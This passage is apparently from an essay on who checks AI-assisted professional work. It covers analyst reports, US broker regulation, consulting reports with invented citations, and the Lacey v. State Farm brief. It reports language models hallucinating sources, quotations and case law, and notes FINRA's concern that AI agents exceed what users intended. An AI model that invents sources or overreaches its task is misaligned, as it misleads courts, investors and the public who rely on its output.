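Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts had used Mercury. Some analysts will have cited FactSet only for an ordinary data table, and some in the comparison group will have used ChatGPT. Both would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

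The selection of reports is a more serious problem. The share of reports that cited FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the FactSet reports published after the launch may differ from the earlier ones. If analysts had started using FactSet for their most difficult cases, those reports might have had more sources and worse forecasts whether or not Mercury helped to write them. Xue and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They got similar results when they classified whole analysts or whole brokers as FactSet users or non-users, and reports that cited rival data platforms showed no such changes. However, they accept that they cannot rule out selection.

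Investors traded less on the FactSet reports. Relative to other reports, trading above the usual level in the three days around publication fell by 21% of the sample average. Investors may have found less new information in the reports, or found the mixture of signals hard to use. The fall is not strong evidence that they had noticed mistakes.

The worry for an adviser or a journalist is that a report can look more thorough while its named analyst has less attention to give each part. An analyst with two hours for checking has just over six minutes per source with 19 sources, and five minutes with 24. An adviser who takes the longer list as a sign of care will think an error less likely and be less inclined to check, when the analyst may also have checked less. This is an inference from the forecasts, because Xue and colleagues did not observe anyone checking.

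### Why another study found better forecasts

Shanthikumar and Yoo reached a more favourable conclusion in *Beyond Automation* (*Journal of Accounting Research*). They found that investment banks' spending on AI was associated with faster forecasts after companies filed their annual reports, particularly once companies began to file in a format that software can read more easily. It was also associated with better forecasts and bolder ones, which depart further from what other analysts expect. The improvement was greatest where private information mattered more and analysts could get it.

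Their explanation, which draws on interviews with analysts, is that software saves analysts time on public documents, and they use that time to find out things the documents don't contain. For example, analysts at banks that invested in AI took part in more of companies' earnings calls. Shanthikumar and Yoo found results consistent with this after Morgan Stanley launched AskResearchGPT, its in-house generative AI tool for research.

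Both studies could be right, because AI can save analysts' attention or take up more of it. A tool that processes an annual report in seconds saves an analyst hours, but one that finds five more sources adds to the reading. Bertomeu and colleagues used Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT to show that access to AI improved analysts' forecasts. Xue and colleagues similarly argue that the ban took away a general tool that mostly saved analysts routine work, whereas Mercury supplied new material.

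The employers differ too. Before the launch, FactSet's users tended to work at smaller brokers and to have heavier workloads. A bank that can build its own research tool can probably also afford more people to check the tool's output. Such a bank may also be improving its research in other ways, in which case some of the apparent benefit of AI would come from better staff or data.

Shanthikumar and Yoo also found that AI investment was associated with analysts covering new companies and industries. In the FactSet study, Xue and colleagues used the number of companies an analyst follows as a measure of overload, and found the loss of accuracy among analysts who followed many. A bank that uses the time AI saves to cover more companies could therefore lose the accuracy it gained.

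### Articles without a broker's name

Outside contributors publish stock analyses on Seeking Alpha, a website with about 20 million active users. Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou ran AI-detection software on about 76,000 of these articles. According to *The AI Content Problem*, from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, the proportion written with AI help rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5% after ChatGPT appeared. It fell steeply after the site began to treat AI use as plagiarism in 2023.

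The researchers compared trading in the ten minutes before and after each article appeared. Volume rose by 15.6% after human-written articles but only 8.0% after those written with AI. The AI articles also attracted fewer comments, and the site's editors were less likely to select them. Articles written with AI moved the market more when the contributor had been on the site for at least 18 months than when the contributor had joined just after ChatGPT's launch. Experienced contributors may use the tool better, which would be a good reason to rely on their names, or readers may trust a familiar name, perhaps only out of habit. Trading volume alone can't show which explanation is right.

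AI did benefit the market as a whole. Contributors who used it published 33.1% more articles than those who did not, and the share of companies that received any coverage rose from roughly 40% to 47%. Shares became easier to trade, and prices reflected news sooner. A mediocre article may be better than none for a small company that nobody wrote about before, but a false figure in it may go uncorrected for longer because few other people follow the company.

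Trading volume and forecast errors are only indirect evidence of whether a note is factually accurate. An analyst can forecast next year's earnings well in a note that misstates the company's debt, or get every fact right and still get the forecast wrong because of an unexpected recession.

### How far investors trust AI summaries

In a survey by Brunswick Group, a communications firm, 54% of institutional investors called AI outputs an important part of their research. Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* reports that 46% had become more likely to skip a company's earnings call and review an AI summary instead. Four in ten trusted AI summaries of financial content as much as those by the sell side. This does not show how much they trusted either, but it suggests that, for a large minority, a broker's name on a summary adds little.

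The Center for Audit Quality, a US body for the auditing profession, ran another survey with KRC Research. Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions* reports that 54% of the institutional investors surveyed said they trust AI-generated insights but verify them, and 33% said they mostly or completely trust them. Two thirds were concerned about hallucinations or incorrect outputs.

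These investors may "verify" an AI summary by comparing it with a broker's note instead of the company's accounts, which reveals little if the analyst got the figure from a similar tool. Analysts seem to have doubts too. In a survey by Christ, Kim and Yip that Xue and colleagues cite, 55% of professional analysts expressed concerns about the accuracy or bias of AI, and only 9% reported that it made their forecasts more accurate.

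### What the analyst certifies

In the US, the SEC's Regulation AC (2003) requires a broker's research report to include a certification by the analyst primarily responsible for it. The analyst must attest that all the views in the report "accurately reflect the research analyst's personal views" (as quoted by FindLaw) and state whether any of their pay is related to those views.

The SEC adopted the rule after news reports that some analysts had published opinions they did not hold while telling large clients something different. The certification therefore concerns whether analysts believe what they publish. An analyst who believes a false debt figure because a language model produced it can sign truthfully. SEC staff estimated that adding the certification and disclosures would take one minute per report, which is long enough for analysts to confirm their own opinions but too short to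 check a company's accounts.

The certification matters more if the analyst has no view. Suppose a model writes the rating and the reasons for it, and the analyst skims the draft and signs. This is close to what Ye calls an "unowned judgment". It is hard to see how the report could reflect the analyst's personal views if the analyst never formed any. The bank can't avoid the problem by removing the analyst's name, because the person primarily responsible for the report must still certify it.

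An exception covers reports that come from a quantitative or technical model and have no identified analyst. The firm itself may then certify that the views in the report accurately reflect its model. This works reasonably well for a formula that ranks shares by price and earnings. It is unclear whether the SEC would apply the exception to a language model. If it did, a firm could truthfully certify a hallucinated figure, because the model did produce it. A firm cannot use the exception if it ties an analyst's pay to the model's performance, because the SEC then treats the results as the analyst's own views.

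Signing the certification doesn't protect the analyst from other claims. The SEC pointed out that analysts can break the general laws against fraud by making recommendations that they don't believe or that have no basis.

### What the broker must check

The broker has the duty closest to verification. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Its rule on research about shares, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, requires brokers to have and enforce policies "reasonably designed to ensure" that the purported facts in their reports come from reliable information and that every rating and target price has a reasonable basis.

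This is a duty to run a system, so a broker that lets analysts publish whatever a model writes may be in breach even if nothing turns out to be false, and one wrong figure does not prove a breach. The rule doesn't specify whether a language model's answer is "reliable information". The natural reading is that the company's accounts are reliable, and that a model's summary of them is reliable only if the broker has good grounds to trust it, for instance from testing. freewritings.law's *FINRA reminds members of regulatory obligations when using generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that FINRA told brokers in 2024 that its rules apply to language models as they do to any other technology.

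Another FINRA rule, Rule 2210, prohibits brokers from making false or misleading statements in any communication, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) restates. The notice also proposes relaxing an existing check. Currently, a *principal*, a registered supervisor at the broker, must approve certain communications to retail customers before the broker uses them. According to freewritings.law's *FINRA proposes amendments to Rule 2210 focusing on modernizing supervision and review* (2026), FINRA would replace this requirement with supervision based on risk. Brokers could then concentrate on the material most likely to do harm, which may be better than having a principal sign hundreds of AI drafts without reading them properly. But some messages would reach customers before any supervisor reviewed them.

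### When a broker passes on someone else's research

Brokers also distribute research by outside firms, for which FINRA's research rule requires less. A broker may not distribute a report if it knows, or has reason to know, that the research is not objective or reliable. It must also have policies to keep out false statements of material fact, but it has to look only for those it should notice from reading the report or can recognise from information it already has.

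In effect, an American broker that distributes a bank's research on a company's shares has to act on red flags but has no general duty to verify the research. Suppose the care-home note had been about the company's shares and such a broker had distributed it. The broker would have to react if the note put the company's debt at twice earnings on one page and four times earnings on another, but it would not have to check the company's accounts.

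If the outside research is *independent*, the broker doesn't have to review it for false statements. Research is independent if the researcher has no ties to the broker that are likely to influence the content, and decides on the content without the broker's input. These conditions guard against bias but not hallucination, so a two-person firm that generates all its notes with a language model could easily meet them. The broker still can't distribute research that it has reason to think unreliable, so it might have to stop distributing the notes if it learned how the firm produced them.

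A broker must label third-party research clearly enough that clients know which person or entity prepared it. Clients can then see which firm to hold responsible, but not whether a model wrote the text. A broker that drafts its own notes with another company's model would probably not benefit from the lighter requirements for third-party research, because the broker still produces the report.

The research rules cover conflicts of interest in far more detail than errors. They prescribe who may decide an analyst's pay, when analysts may trade, and which business ties a report must disclose. Enforcement has reflected this emphasis in at least one case. Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241* records that FINRA fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million over disclosures in research reports and its supervision of them. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, wants to simplify some of the conflict disclosures.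 Its *Form Meets Function* argues that disclosing conflicts the analysts themselves don't know about does little for investors. If SIFMA is right, brokers could usefully spend some of the effort they put into those disclosures on checking facts.

The SEC exempted newspapers and general business publications from Regulation AC, so their reporters can repeat a target price without a certification from anybody. Fraud law, rather than Regulation AC, determines whether an investor can sue someone who merely repeated a false statement.

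### FINRA's advice on generative AI

Each year FINRA publishes a report on the risks its examiners see at brokers. According to the latest, published on 7 December 2026, a quarter of member firms had told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes how FINRA is especially concerned about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human involvement. These agents can go beyond what the user intended and compound hallucinated errors.

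Errors could compound in research. An agent might find a company's accounts, extract the debt, divide it by earnings, compare the ratio with competitors' and write a paragraph about the result. If each of the five steps is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent and never cancel out, the paragraph is right about 90% of the time. A person who reads only the finished paragraph can't easily tell which step failed. FINRA recommends detailed logs of what agents do, narrow access to the firm's systems and clear authority to shut an agent down.

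The previous year's report covered record-keeping in more detail. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA encouraged brokers to log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check the outputs for errors. Summarising documents was still the most common use of generative AI at these firms.

The logs would be a provenance record. If the care-home figure turned out to be false, the bank could find out whether the model had invented it, the database had held an old number, or the analyst had mistyped it. But an adviser deciding whether to repeat the figure couldn't see the logs, because they would stay inside the bank. Brokers also don't have to keep such logs unless another rule requires it, because FINRA states that its annual report creates no new legal requirements.

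## Consulting reports with invented sources: Deloitte in Australia and EY in Canada

In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm and EY's Canadian firm each published a report that cited works that do not exist. Deloitte and EY, with KPMG and PwC, make up the "Big Four" accounting and consulting networks. The Australian government paid for Deloitte's report, whereas EY gave its report away to attract clients. Anyone can look up the sources in a report's footnotes, but footnotes make a report more believable even to people who never do, because they suggest that the writers looked the sources up.

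### Deloitte's review of welfare penalties

Australia automates some of the penalties for welfare recipients who miss obligations such as job-search appointments. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review whether the computer system behind these penalties was working as intended. CFO Dive reports that the contract was originally worth about A$440,000 (US$290,000). The department published Deloitte's 237-page final report on its website in July 2025.

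Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, whose title was outside her field. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, quotes Rudge as saying the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". Rudge alerted journalists, and the Australian Financial Review broke the story in late August.

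One journalist had sent four examples to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August, in an enquiry the department later released with other letters and emails under freedom-of-information law. Two of the examples were books attributed to Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. Deloitte had cited one of the books on five pages. A journal article attributed to another academic, Carolyn Adams, also appeared not to exist.

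The last example cited a real article by Terry Carney, with the right journal, year and issue but the wrong title. Deloitte had used it to justify design principles for the software, such as modularity, but according to the journalist, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Someone would have had to read the article, not just find it, to discover that it did not support Deloitte's point.

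Deloitte had also attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judge, and its summary of *Amato*, a case about automated welfare debts, contained errors. The invented quotation was worse than a garbled title because a judge's words are evidence in a report about whether a government system works as the law intends.

### How the false references got in

Before the review, the employment department considered the business case for using AI and agreed that Deloitte could use specific tools to analyse computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had also used generative AI for two publishing tasks, summarising a legal case and "completing and formatting citations". It confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors.

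The approval process had covered the use of AI that looked risky but missed its use on references, which looked clerical. Having a model format a complete reference is fairly safe, but if the reference is partial, the model may invent whatever is missing. A tired employee who pastes in "Crawford, rule of law, welfare" may not think of this as research.

Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, wrote to Deloitte on 8 September. She complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed references without telling the department that AI was the cause. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance otherwise, and Rishniw asked the firm to correct this in writing. Deloitte had also acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

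The revised report, which the department published on 3 October, disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. However, Deloitte's covering letter makes clear that the disclosure concerned the agreed tool, which the department had licensed and hosted for the technical work. The letter's list of changes includes corrected citations but does not state that AI had helped to write the faulty ones.

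A reader of the revised report could easily conclude that the department's own tool had invented the references. According to the letters, the errors came from a different task from the one the department had approved, although the letters do not name the tool that Deloitte's staff used for the citations. A general statement that "AI was used" does not show which task caused the errors, so a useful provenance record would have to connect each use of a model to the part of the report it affected.

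### What the department owed its readers

When the department published the report, it passed Deloitte's claims on to people who had no part in commissioning it, including some who faced penalties under the system Deloitte had reviewed. These readers had reason to trust the report, since they could infer from Deloitte's name that experts had done the work and from the department's that the client had accepted it.

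The department had some excuse for not checking everything. It had paid for expertise and an independent view, and repeating the entire review would have defeated the purpose. Rishniw wrote that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance". But looking up references is much less work than reviewing a computer system. If one in ten references in a long report is false, someone who looks up 20 at random and can recognise a false one has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^20). At five minutes each, this would take under two hours.

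The department had more reason than most readers to make such a check, because it could have stopped the errors before anyone else relied on them. An agency that publishes an outside review of its own system is also using the reviewer's name to vouch for its own conduct, so it should take more care than one that merely adds somebody else's report to a library. Deloitte deserves most of the blame, because it wrote the report and knew, or could have found out, how its staff had prepared the references. But in Thompson's terms, a narrow description of the failure, such as "nobody looked up the references before publication", applies to people in both organisations.

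The department also owed readers a prompt warning that some references were in doubt. Six weeks passed between the journalist's enquiry and the revised report, and people might have relied on the report in the meantime. Investigating the errors properly takes time, but the department could have issued the warning first.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect any of its findings or recommendations, and the department told CFO Dive that "the substance" of the review had been retained. This may well be true of the findings about computer code, which came from technical work. It is harder to accept on trust where the report argued from legal sources. If a recommendation stays the same after its source is removed, either other evidence supports it or the source never contributed anything. Readers need to know which, and they can't learn that from a corrected footnote.

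Deloitte was also not the ideal party to decide whether the report's substance stood. Its letter describes an "independent review" of the documents, but Deloitte's own Chief Risk Officer directed it. The released letters contain no sign that the department examined the findings itself. If it did not, it was again passing on Deloitte's assurance when it said the substance stood.

Another Australian government report raised a similar question in August 2026. Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026) describes an A$3.48 million evaluation of age-checking technology, which the communications minister had published in support of Australia's social media ban for under-16s. The Guardian found errors in six citations in one part of it. The British organisation behind the report admitted using ChatGPT to shorten some paragraphs but denied that AI had produced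 the citations. Most of the report relies on the organisation's own product tests, and the citations are concentrated in a chapter on emerging technology, so a reader can see roughly which conclusions the faulty ones could affect.

### EY's missing McKinsey report

EY's *Points of Attack* (2025) warned retailers and airlines that criminals were stealing customers' loyalty points. The 44-page report names three EY staff, two of them partners, as its writers. EY's consultants in Canada used the report to market their cybersecurity services, according to a Financial Times article reposted by BIIA, a trade association for business-information companies.

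GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined EY's report in May 2026. It concluded that 16 of the 27 references were hallucinations, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. One was a 2022 "Loyalty Economics Report" attributed to the consulting firm McKinsey. EY cited it for the estimate that $200 billion in rewards had gone unredeemed worldwide, but the link led only to McKinsey's homepage. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* states that no such report exists and traces the reference to a blog post on a small financial technology site.

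In that post, *Points to Value*, Salazar Genovez (2025) listed the same McKinsey report and summarised it as "estimates $200B in unredeemed rewards globally". EY's summary is the same except that it spells out "billion". The post appeared on 26 May 2025, seven weeks before the date on EY's report. Salazar Genovez runs a company that turns loyalty points into tradable tokens, so a large estimate of unused points helped to sell its product.

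Wording this close suggests that an EY employee, or a model searching the web for them, copied the reference from the post. Both writers may instead have used a language model that invented the same source twice. In either case, nobody involved seems to have opened the McKinsey report, because it did not exist.

### Which claims travelled further

GPTZero also found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity had cited EY's report, and that the Canberra Times had referred to it in an article that ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers. The texts show that the invented McKinsey report had not reached all of them.

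EY staff promoted the report in a web article, *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards* (Regen, Handa and Galletto). The newspaper article, *Don't click that link* (Mascarenhas, 2026), appeared on 9 February 2026 and was mostly about scam messages to customers of the airline Qantas. The Oberon Review, a local paper in New South Wales, also ran it, and the news site Aviation A2Z (2026) retold the story a day later.

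| Where the claim appeared | Claim | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Salazar Genovez's blog post | $200 billion in unredeemed rewards | The McKinsey report that does not exist |
| EY's report | $200 billion in unredeemed rewards | The same McKinsey report |
| EY's report | Companies take 150 to 180 days on average to detect loyalty fraud | None beside the claim |
| EY's web article by Regen and colleagues | $200 billion in unredeemed value | None |
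| Oberon Review and other newspapers | Points are a "prime target", and thefts go unnoticed for weeks or months | EY |
| Aviation A2Z | Stolen points go unnoticed for weeks or months | "A recent industry report", by way of another newspaper |
| Chatbots that GPTZero questioned | The average time to detect loyalty fraud | EY |

The newspapers printed neither the McKinsey citation nor the $200 billion figure. The citation appeared only in EY's list of resources. The figure appeared in EY's web article, but without McKinsey's name, so only EY's reputation supported a number that seems to have come from a blog.

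The newspapers repeated vaguer claims about thieves targeting loyalty points and some thefts going unnoticed for months. Both claims are probably true, and nobody has shown them to be false, but EY's report was poor evidence for them.

Mascarenhas also altered the claims in retelling them. The article quotes "shadow currency" as a description from EY's report, but the report doesn't use that phrase and calls the points "secondary wallets". Mascarenhas blames undetected thefts partly on travellers who rarely check their accounts, whereas EY mainly blamed companies for weak monitoring. A Qantas customer who read the article might reasonably check their balance more often, which would do no harm, but an airline that learned about the problem only from the article might overlook its own part in it.

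The chatbots' answers are limited evidence that EY's figure spread. GPTZero asked them for the average time to detect loyalty fraud in almost exactly EY's words, so a search tool was likely to find EY's report. The test shows that the chatbots could repeat an unsupported figure and attribute it to EY. It doesn't show how many people asked such a question, or that the figure is wrong.

### Signs a reader could have noticed

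Some of the report's problems were visible without outside research, including contradictory values for loyalty points. On page 4, EY valued all the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion and stated that 30–50% of them go unused, which would make the unused points worth about $60–100 billion. On page 10, it valued the unused points alone at over $200 billion, which would make all points worth about $400–670 billion if the same 30–50% went unused.

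Other numbers came from real sources but changed meaning as they were repeated. EY reported an 89% rise in loyalty fraud, but gave the period as "since 2019" on one page and as 2018 to 2019 on another. It also reported that 72% of loyalty programmes had experienced fraud, and attributed that statistic to two different companies. GPTZero found the statistic on both companies' websites, but it seems to have originated in a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos.

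Checking the references would have been quick as well. Sixteen of the 27 were false, so a person who looked up three at random would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one false reference. But a travel journalist writing about a text-message scam had little reason to check. EY's name made errors seem unlikely, and the newspaper stood to lose almost nothing if it repeated one, partly because newspapers have some legal protection when they repeat others' statements. EY's partners had the same information and far more to lose.

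Some of the news coverage of EY's mistakes introduced new ones. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) changed the $200 billion to US$200 million. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that nearly three-quarters of the references were hallucinations, but the actual share was 16 of 27, or 59%. The magazine probably confused this with GPTZero's separate estimate that AI had written 72% of the report. People made such mistakes long before language models, and a reader who trusts a journalist to have checked a consultancy's numbers also risks picking up the journalist's errors.

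### KPMG, PwC and Accenture

More cases followed in 2026. In June, KPMG withdrew a report on how companies use AI agents after the KPMG instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* judged only 5 of its 45 citations accurate. It found altered or invented details in another 28 and judged 12 too vague to trace. The report had cited a Japanese railway's 2019 press release as evidence that the railway used AI agents, but the release did not mention AI. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, adds that the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them. By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report, and chatbots were citing it. In July, PwC faced similar criticism over reports from its Middle East business, which The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought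 leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes as designed to win consulting work. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, says they contained made-up sources and a web address ending in "chatgpt.com". TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* dates the reports to between 2024 and 2026. In November, Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reported as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies in a paper by Accenture, another large consultancy. All of the Big Four had now published such reports, but nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many reports GPTZero scanned and found to be clean.

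### How far to trust GPTZero's counts

GPTZero found most of these errors with Hallucination Check, a tool it sells, so the company benefits when false citations seem common. Its articles on EY and KPMG both end by inviting readers to try the tool. GPTZero acknowledges that the tool raises a fair number of false alarms, because it flags any citation it cannot verify online. For EY's report, a member of staff checked the results by hand.

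Even so, some of the 16 may be real articles that have moved. GPTZero counts one reference to an article on the security news site BleepingComputer as a hallucination because the page "has been removed or never existed". But its definition of a hallucination excludes dead links, since people produce those too.

KPMG's count of five accurate citations out of 45 needs care for a different reason. It mostly reflects wrong titles, authors and dates, and a badly formatted reference can still lead to good evidence. GPTZero also assessed whether the sources supported KPMG's claims. Of the 33 sources it could identify with some confidence, 12 supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. This result is less dramatic than five in 45 but arguably more damaging, because careless formatting can't explain it.

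The best independent confirmation comes from the Financial Times' reporting on KPMG, because the newspaper heard directly from organisations that knew whether the claims about them were true. TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* reports that the Financial Times and other publications also confirmed the hallucinations in PwC's reports. The Financial Times article on EY adds less confirmation because it mostly attributes the findings to GPTZero. But EY withdrew its report, and anyone with a copy can see the conflicting uses of $200 billion and the McKinsey reference that leads to a homepage.

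### A refund for one client

Under Deloitte's contract, the last instalment was payment for a final report that met professional quality standards. Rishniw argued that the report had not met those standards and that Deloitte had broken its own disclosure policy, and demanded A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte repaid it without the department having to sue or show that the errors had cost it anything. By contrast, the councils that bought the Rembrandt notes had no contract with S&P and spent years in court to recover their losses.

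Deloitte refunded a little over a fifth of the original contract value. Barbara Pocock, an Australian senator, thought it should return the whole fee. She said Deloitte had made the kinds of mistakes that would get a first-year university student into deep trouble. Whether a fifth was enough depends on how much of the review remained useful. That is hard for outsiders to judge, because Deloitte and its client both had an interest in saying that its substance was still valid.

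The refund also went only to the department. If the review had missed a fault in the penalty system, a welfare recipient who lost a payment because of that fault would have received nothing. Readers benefited indirectly, because the department could insist on a corrected report and publish it. Rishniw had also asked for a statement on how Deloitte had verified the references, which an ordinary reader could hardly have demanded.

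A contract does not guarantee a refund. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a 526-page plan for health workers that Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid nearly C$1.6 million for it. A local news outlet found that the plan cited invented papers, including in its cost-effectiveness analyses, and named real researchers as co-authors of work they had not done. Deloitte said that it stood by its recommendations and had used AI only to support a small number of citations. It promised corrections, but in late November 2025 the plan was still on the government's website and neither side had announced a refund.

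### A withdrawal for everyone else

EY told the Financial Times that it had removed the loyalty report, was reviewing how it had come to publish it, and had not connected the study to work for any client. That answers the worry that a client had paid for false research, but it does little to reassure other readers. Throughout the report, EY had recommended security measures to retailers, hoping some would become clients.

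Those readers had paid nothing, so EY had nothing to refund. A retailer that spent money because of the report would struggle to win damages. The report ended with a notice that it was for general information and that readers should not rely on it as professional advice. This notice would probably protect EY better than S&P's disclaimers protected S&P, because EY, like Heller in *Hedley Byrne*, provided its information for free. The report was also addressed to a whole industry, so a duty of care would be hard to establish under *Caparo*.

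Removing the report stopped new readers from downloading it from EY's website and made the errors harder to examine. Going Concern had planned to check the references itself before writing about them, but EY took the report down first. Deloitte's replacement at least included a section stating that it superseded the July version, and a reader with both versions could compare them.

EY's withdrawal of the report also left copies of its claims unchanged on other websites. Mascarenhas's article was still online on 17 June 2026, a month after EY had removed the report it cited. EY could have contacted the Canberra Times, but it had no list of everyone who had quoted the report, and a machine-readable record of sources would have helped only if publishers had kept it attached to the claims. A newspaper reader who heard about the withdrawal could at least have connected it with the article, which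 named EY, but Aviation A2Z identified its source only as "a recent industry report".

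## Lacey v. State Farm: AI research passed between two law firms

False citations are more likely to be discovered in a court filing than in a consulting report, because judges look up cases and opposing lawyers have good reason to search for mistakes. In April 2025, a retired judge in California looked up two authorities from a brief and could not find them as cited. Two law firms had worked on the brief, and each had left the checking to the other.

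The firms represented Jackie Lacey, who accused the insurer State Farm of denying or delaying a claim in bad faith. Lacey wanted to see internal notes by State Farm's claims staff, and State Farm argued that legal privilege allowed it to withhold them. The federal court had appointed Michael Wilner, the retired judge, as *special master*, an outsider who handles part of a case for the court. He told both sides to file short briefs on the privilege dispute by 14 April.

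### How the false citations got into the brief

Trent Copeland, the most senior lawyer on Lacey's team, worked at Ellis George and had a trial starting on the day the brief was due. To save time, he prepared an outline with Google's Gemini and two AI research tools sold to lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. On 9 April he emailed the outline to a partner and an associate at the other firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI.

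The K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief checked the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline, which he believed somebody had already checked. He had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. The partner assumed that Ellis George would check the citations before filing, while Copeland assumed that the people drafting the brief would do it. K&L Gates blocked its own lawyers from using AI tools without training, but they could still receive AI research by email.

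About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two cited cases did not exist. One invented case, *Booth v. Allstate*, supposedly held that an insurer "cannot assert privilege to shield evidence of bad faith", which was almost exactly what Lacey needed to establish. Copeland could not tell whether a tool had produced the errors or he had made some while copying his notes.

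Wilner emailed the lawyers on the afternoon of 14 April about *Booth* and a quotation he could not find in a real case. About two hours later they filed a revised brief that replaced both. In the covering email, the associate wrote that the references had been "inadvertently included". The revised brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Wilner learned that AI was involved only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

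He wrote that the citations had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked them up, and that he had almost included them in a judicial order. Other lawyers could then have cited the order as a court's authority for the invented law. The ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms* quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh as saying that all firms, "however large and respected", need their submissions thoroughly checked.

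### Why the firms paid and the lawyers did not

In May 2025, Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered fees that State Farm had advanced for Wilner's work on the matter, and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs (Mealey's, *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys’ AI Briefing Errors*, 2025). Those costs came to nearly $25,000, but Wilner thought full compensation was unnecessary for deterrence.

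Wilner also struck out Lacey's briefs and refused everything they asked for, so State Farm did not have to hand over the disputed notes, describe them in more detail or let him inspect them privately. These rulings may well have mattered more than the money, and they hurt Lacey, whom Wilner described as clearly not at fault.

The lawyers had argued that the brief's legal principles were sound even where its citations were wrong, and that the errors had not harmed State Farm because both sides filed at the same time. Neither argument persuaded Wilner. The lawyers had, however, agreed to pay for the extra time he spent.

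Wilner did not penalise any individual lawyer. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and accepted the lawyers' admissions and apologies as full and sincere. Copeland took on the role that Elish calls a moral crumple zone when he said that the problem "began with me—full stop". But others also failed to check, so I think Wilner was right not to treat it as one man's mistake. Because the firms were jointly and severally liable, State Farm did not need to prove which was more at fault.

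In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided on 13 November 2026, a Delaware judge did the reverse, sparing the firm and making the lawyer pay $2,500 himself. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes how the lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist and "corrected" them by removing the quotation marks, which left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The different results make some sense, because the checking in *Lacey* failed between two firms, whereas the lawyer in *Leiske* knew the risks and mishandled his own correction.

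K&L Gates had argued that it should pay nothing because it had not used AI, had not signed or filed the brief, and had no reason to doubt a trusted co-counsel. Wilner accepted that its lawyers had not known about the AI and wrote that Copeland's silence had put them "in harm's way". But he found their conduct "deeply troubling" because they had not checked the research and, after his email, had removed only the errors he had pointed out. Not knowing about the AI did not excuse them, since they should have checked the citations regardless of their source.

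Wilner could punish the firms under the court's inherent powers only if he found conduct "tantamount to bad faith". He found that they had been reckless and had the improper purpose of influencing his analysis. That finding seems weak for the original brief, since every brief is meant to influence a judge and nobody knew this one was false. It is more convincing for the revised brief, which the lawyers sent with a reassuring explanation after a clear warning.

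### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs most papers filed in US federal civil cases. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who fails to make a reasonable inquiry breaks the rule even if they don't know that a citation is false.

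The US Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989) that a lawyer who signs cannot leave this judgement to a trusted subordinate or partner. Two years later, in *Business Guides*, it applied the same reasoning to clients who sign court papers themselves. The duty is *non-delegable*, so signers may hand over the work but are still responsible for the result. For example, a partner who asks an associate or a piece of software to look up the cases can't shift the blame to them if the check fails.

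*Pavelic* also held that courts could punish only the signer under Rule 11, not the signer's firm. A 1993 amendment reversed this, so a firm now normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. The amended rule also covers lawyers who file a paper or later argue for it in court.

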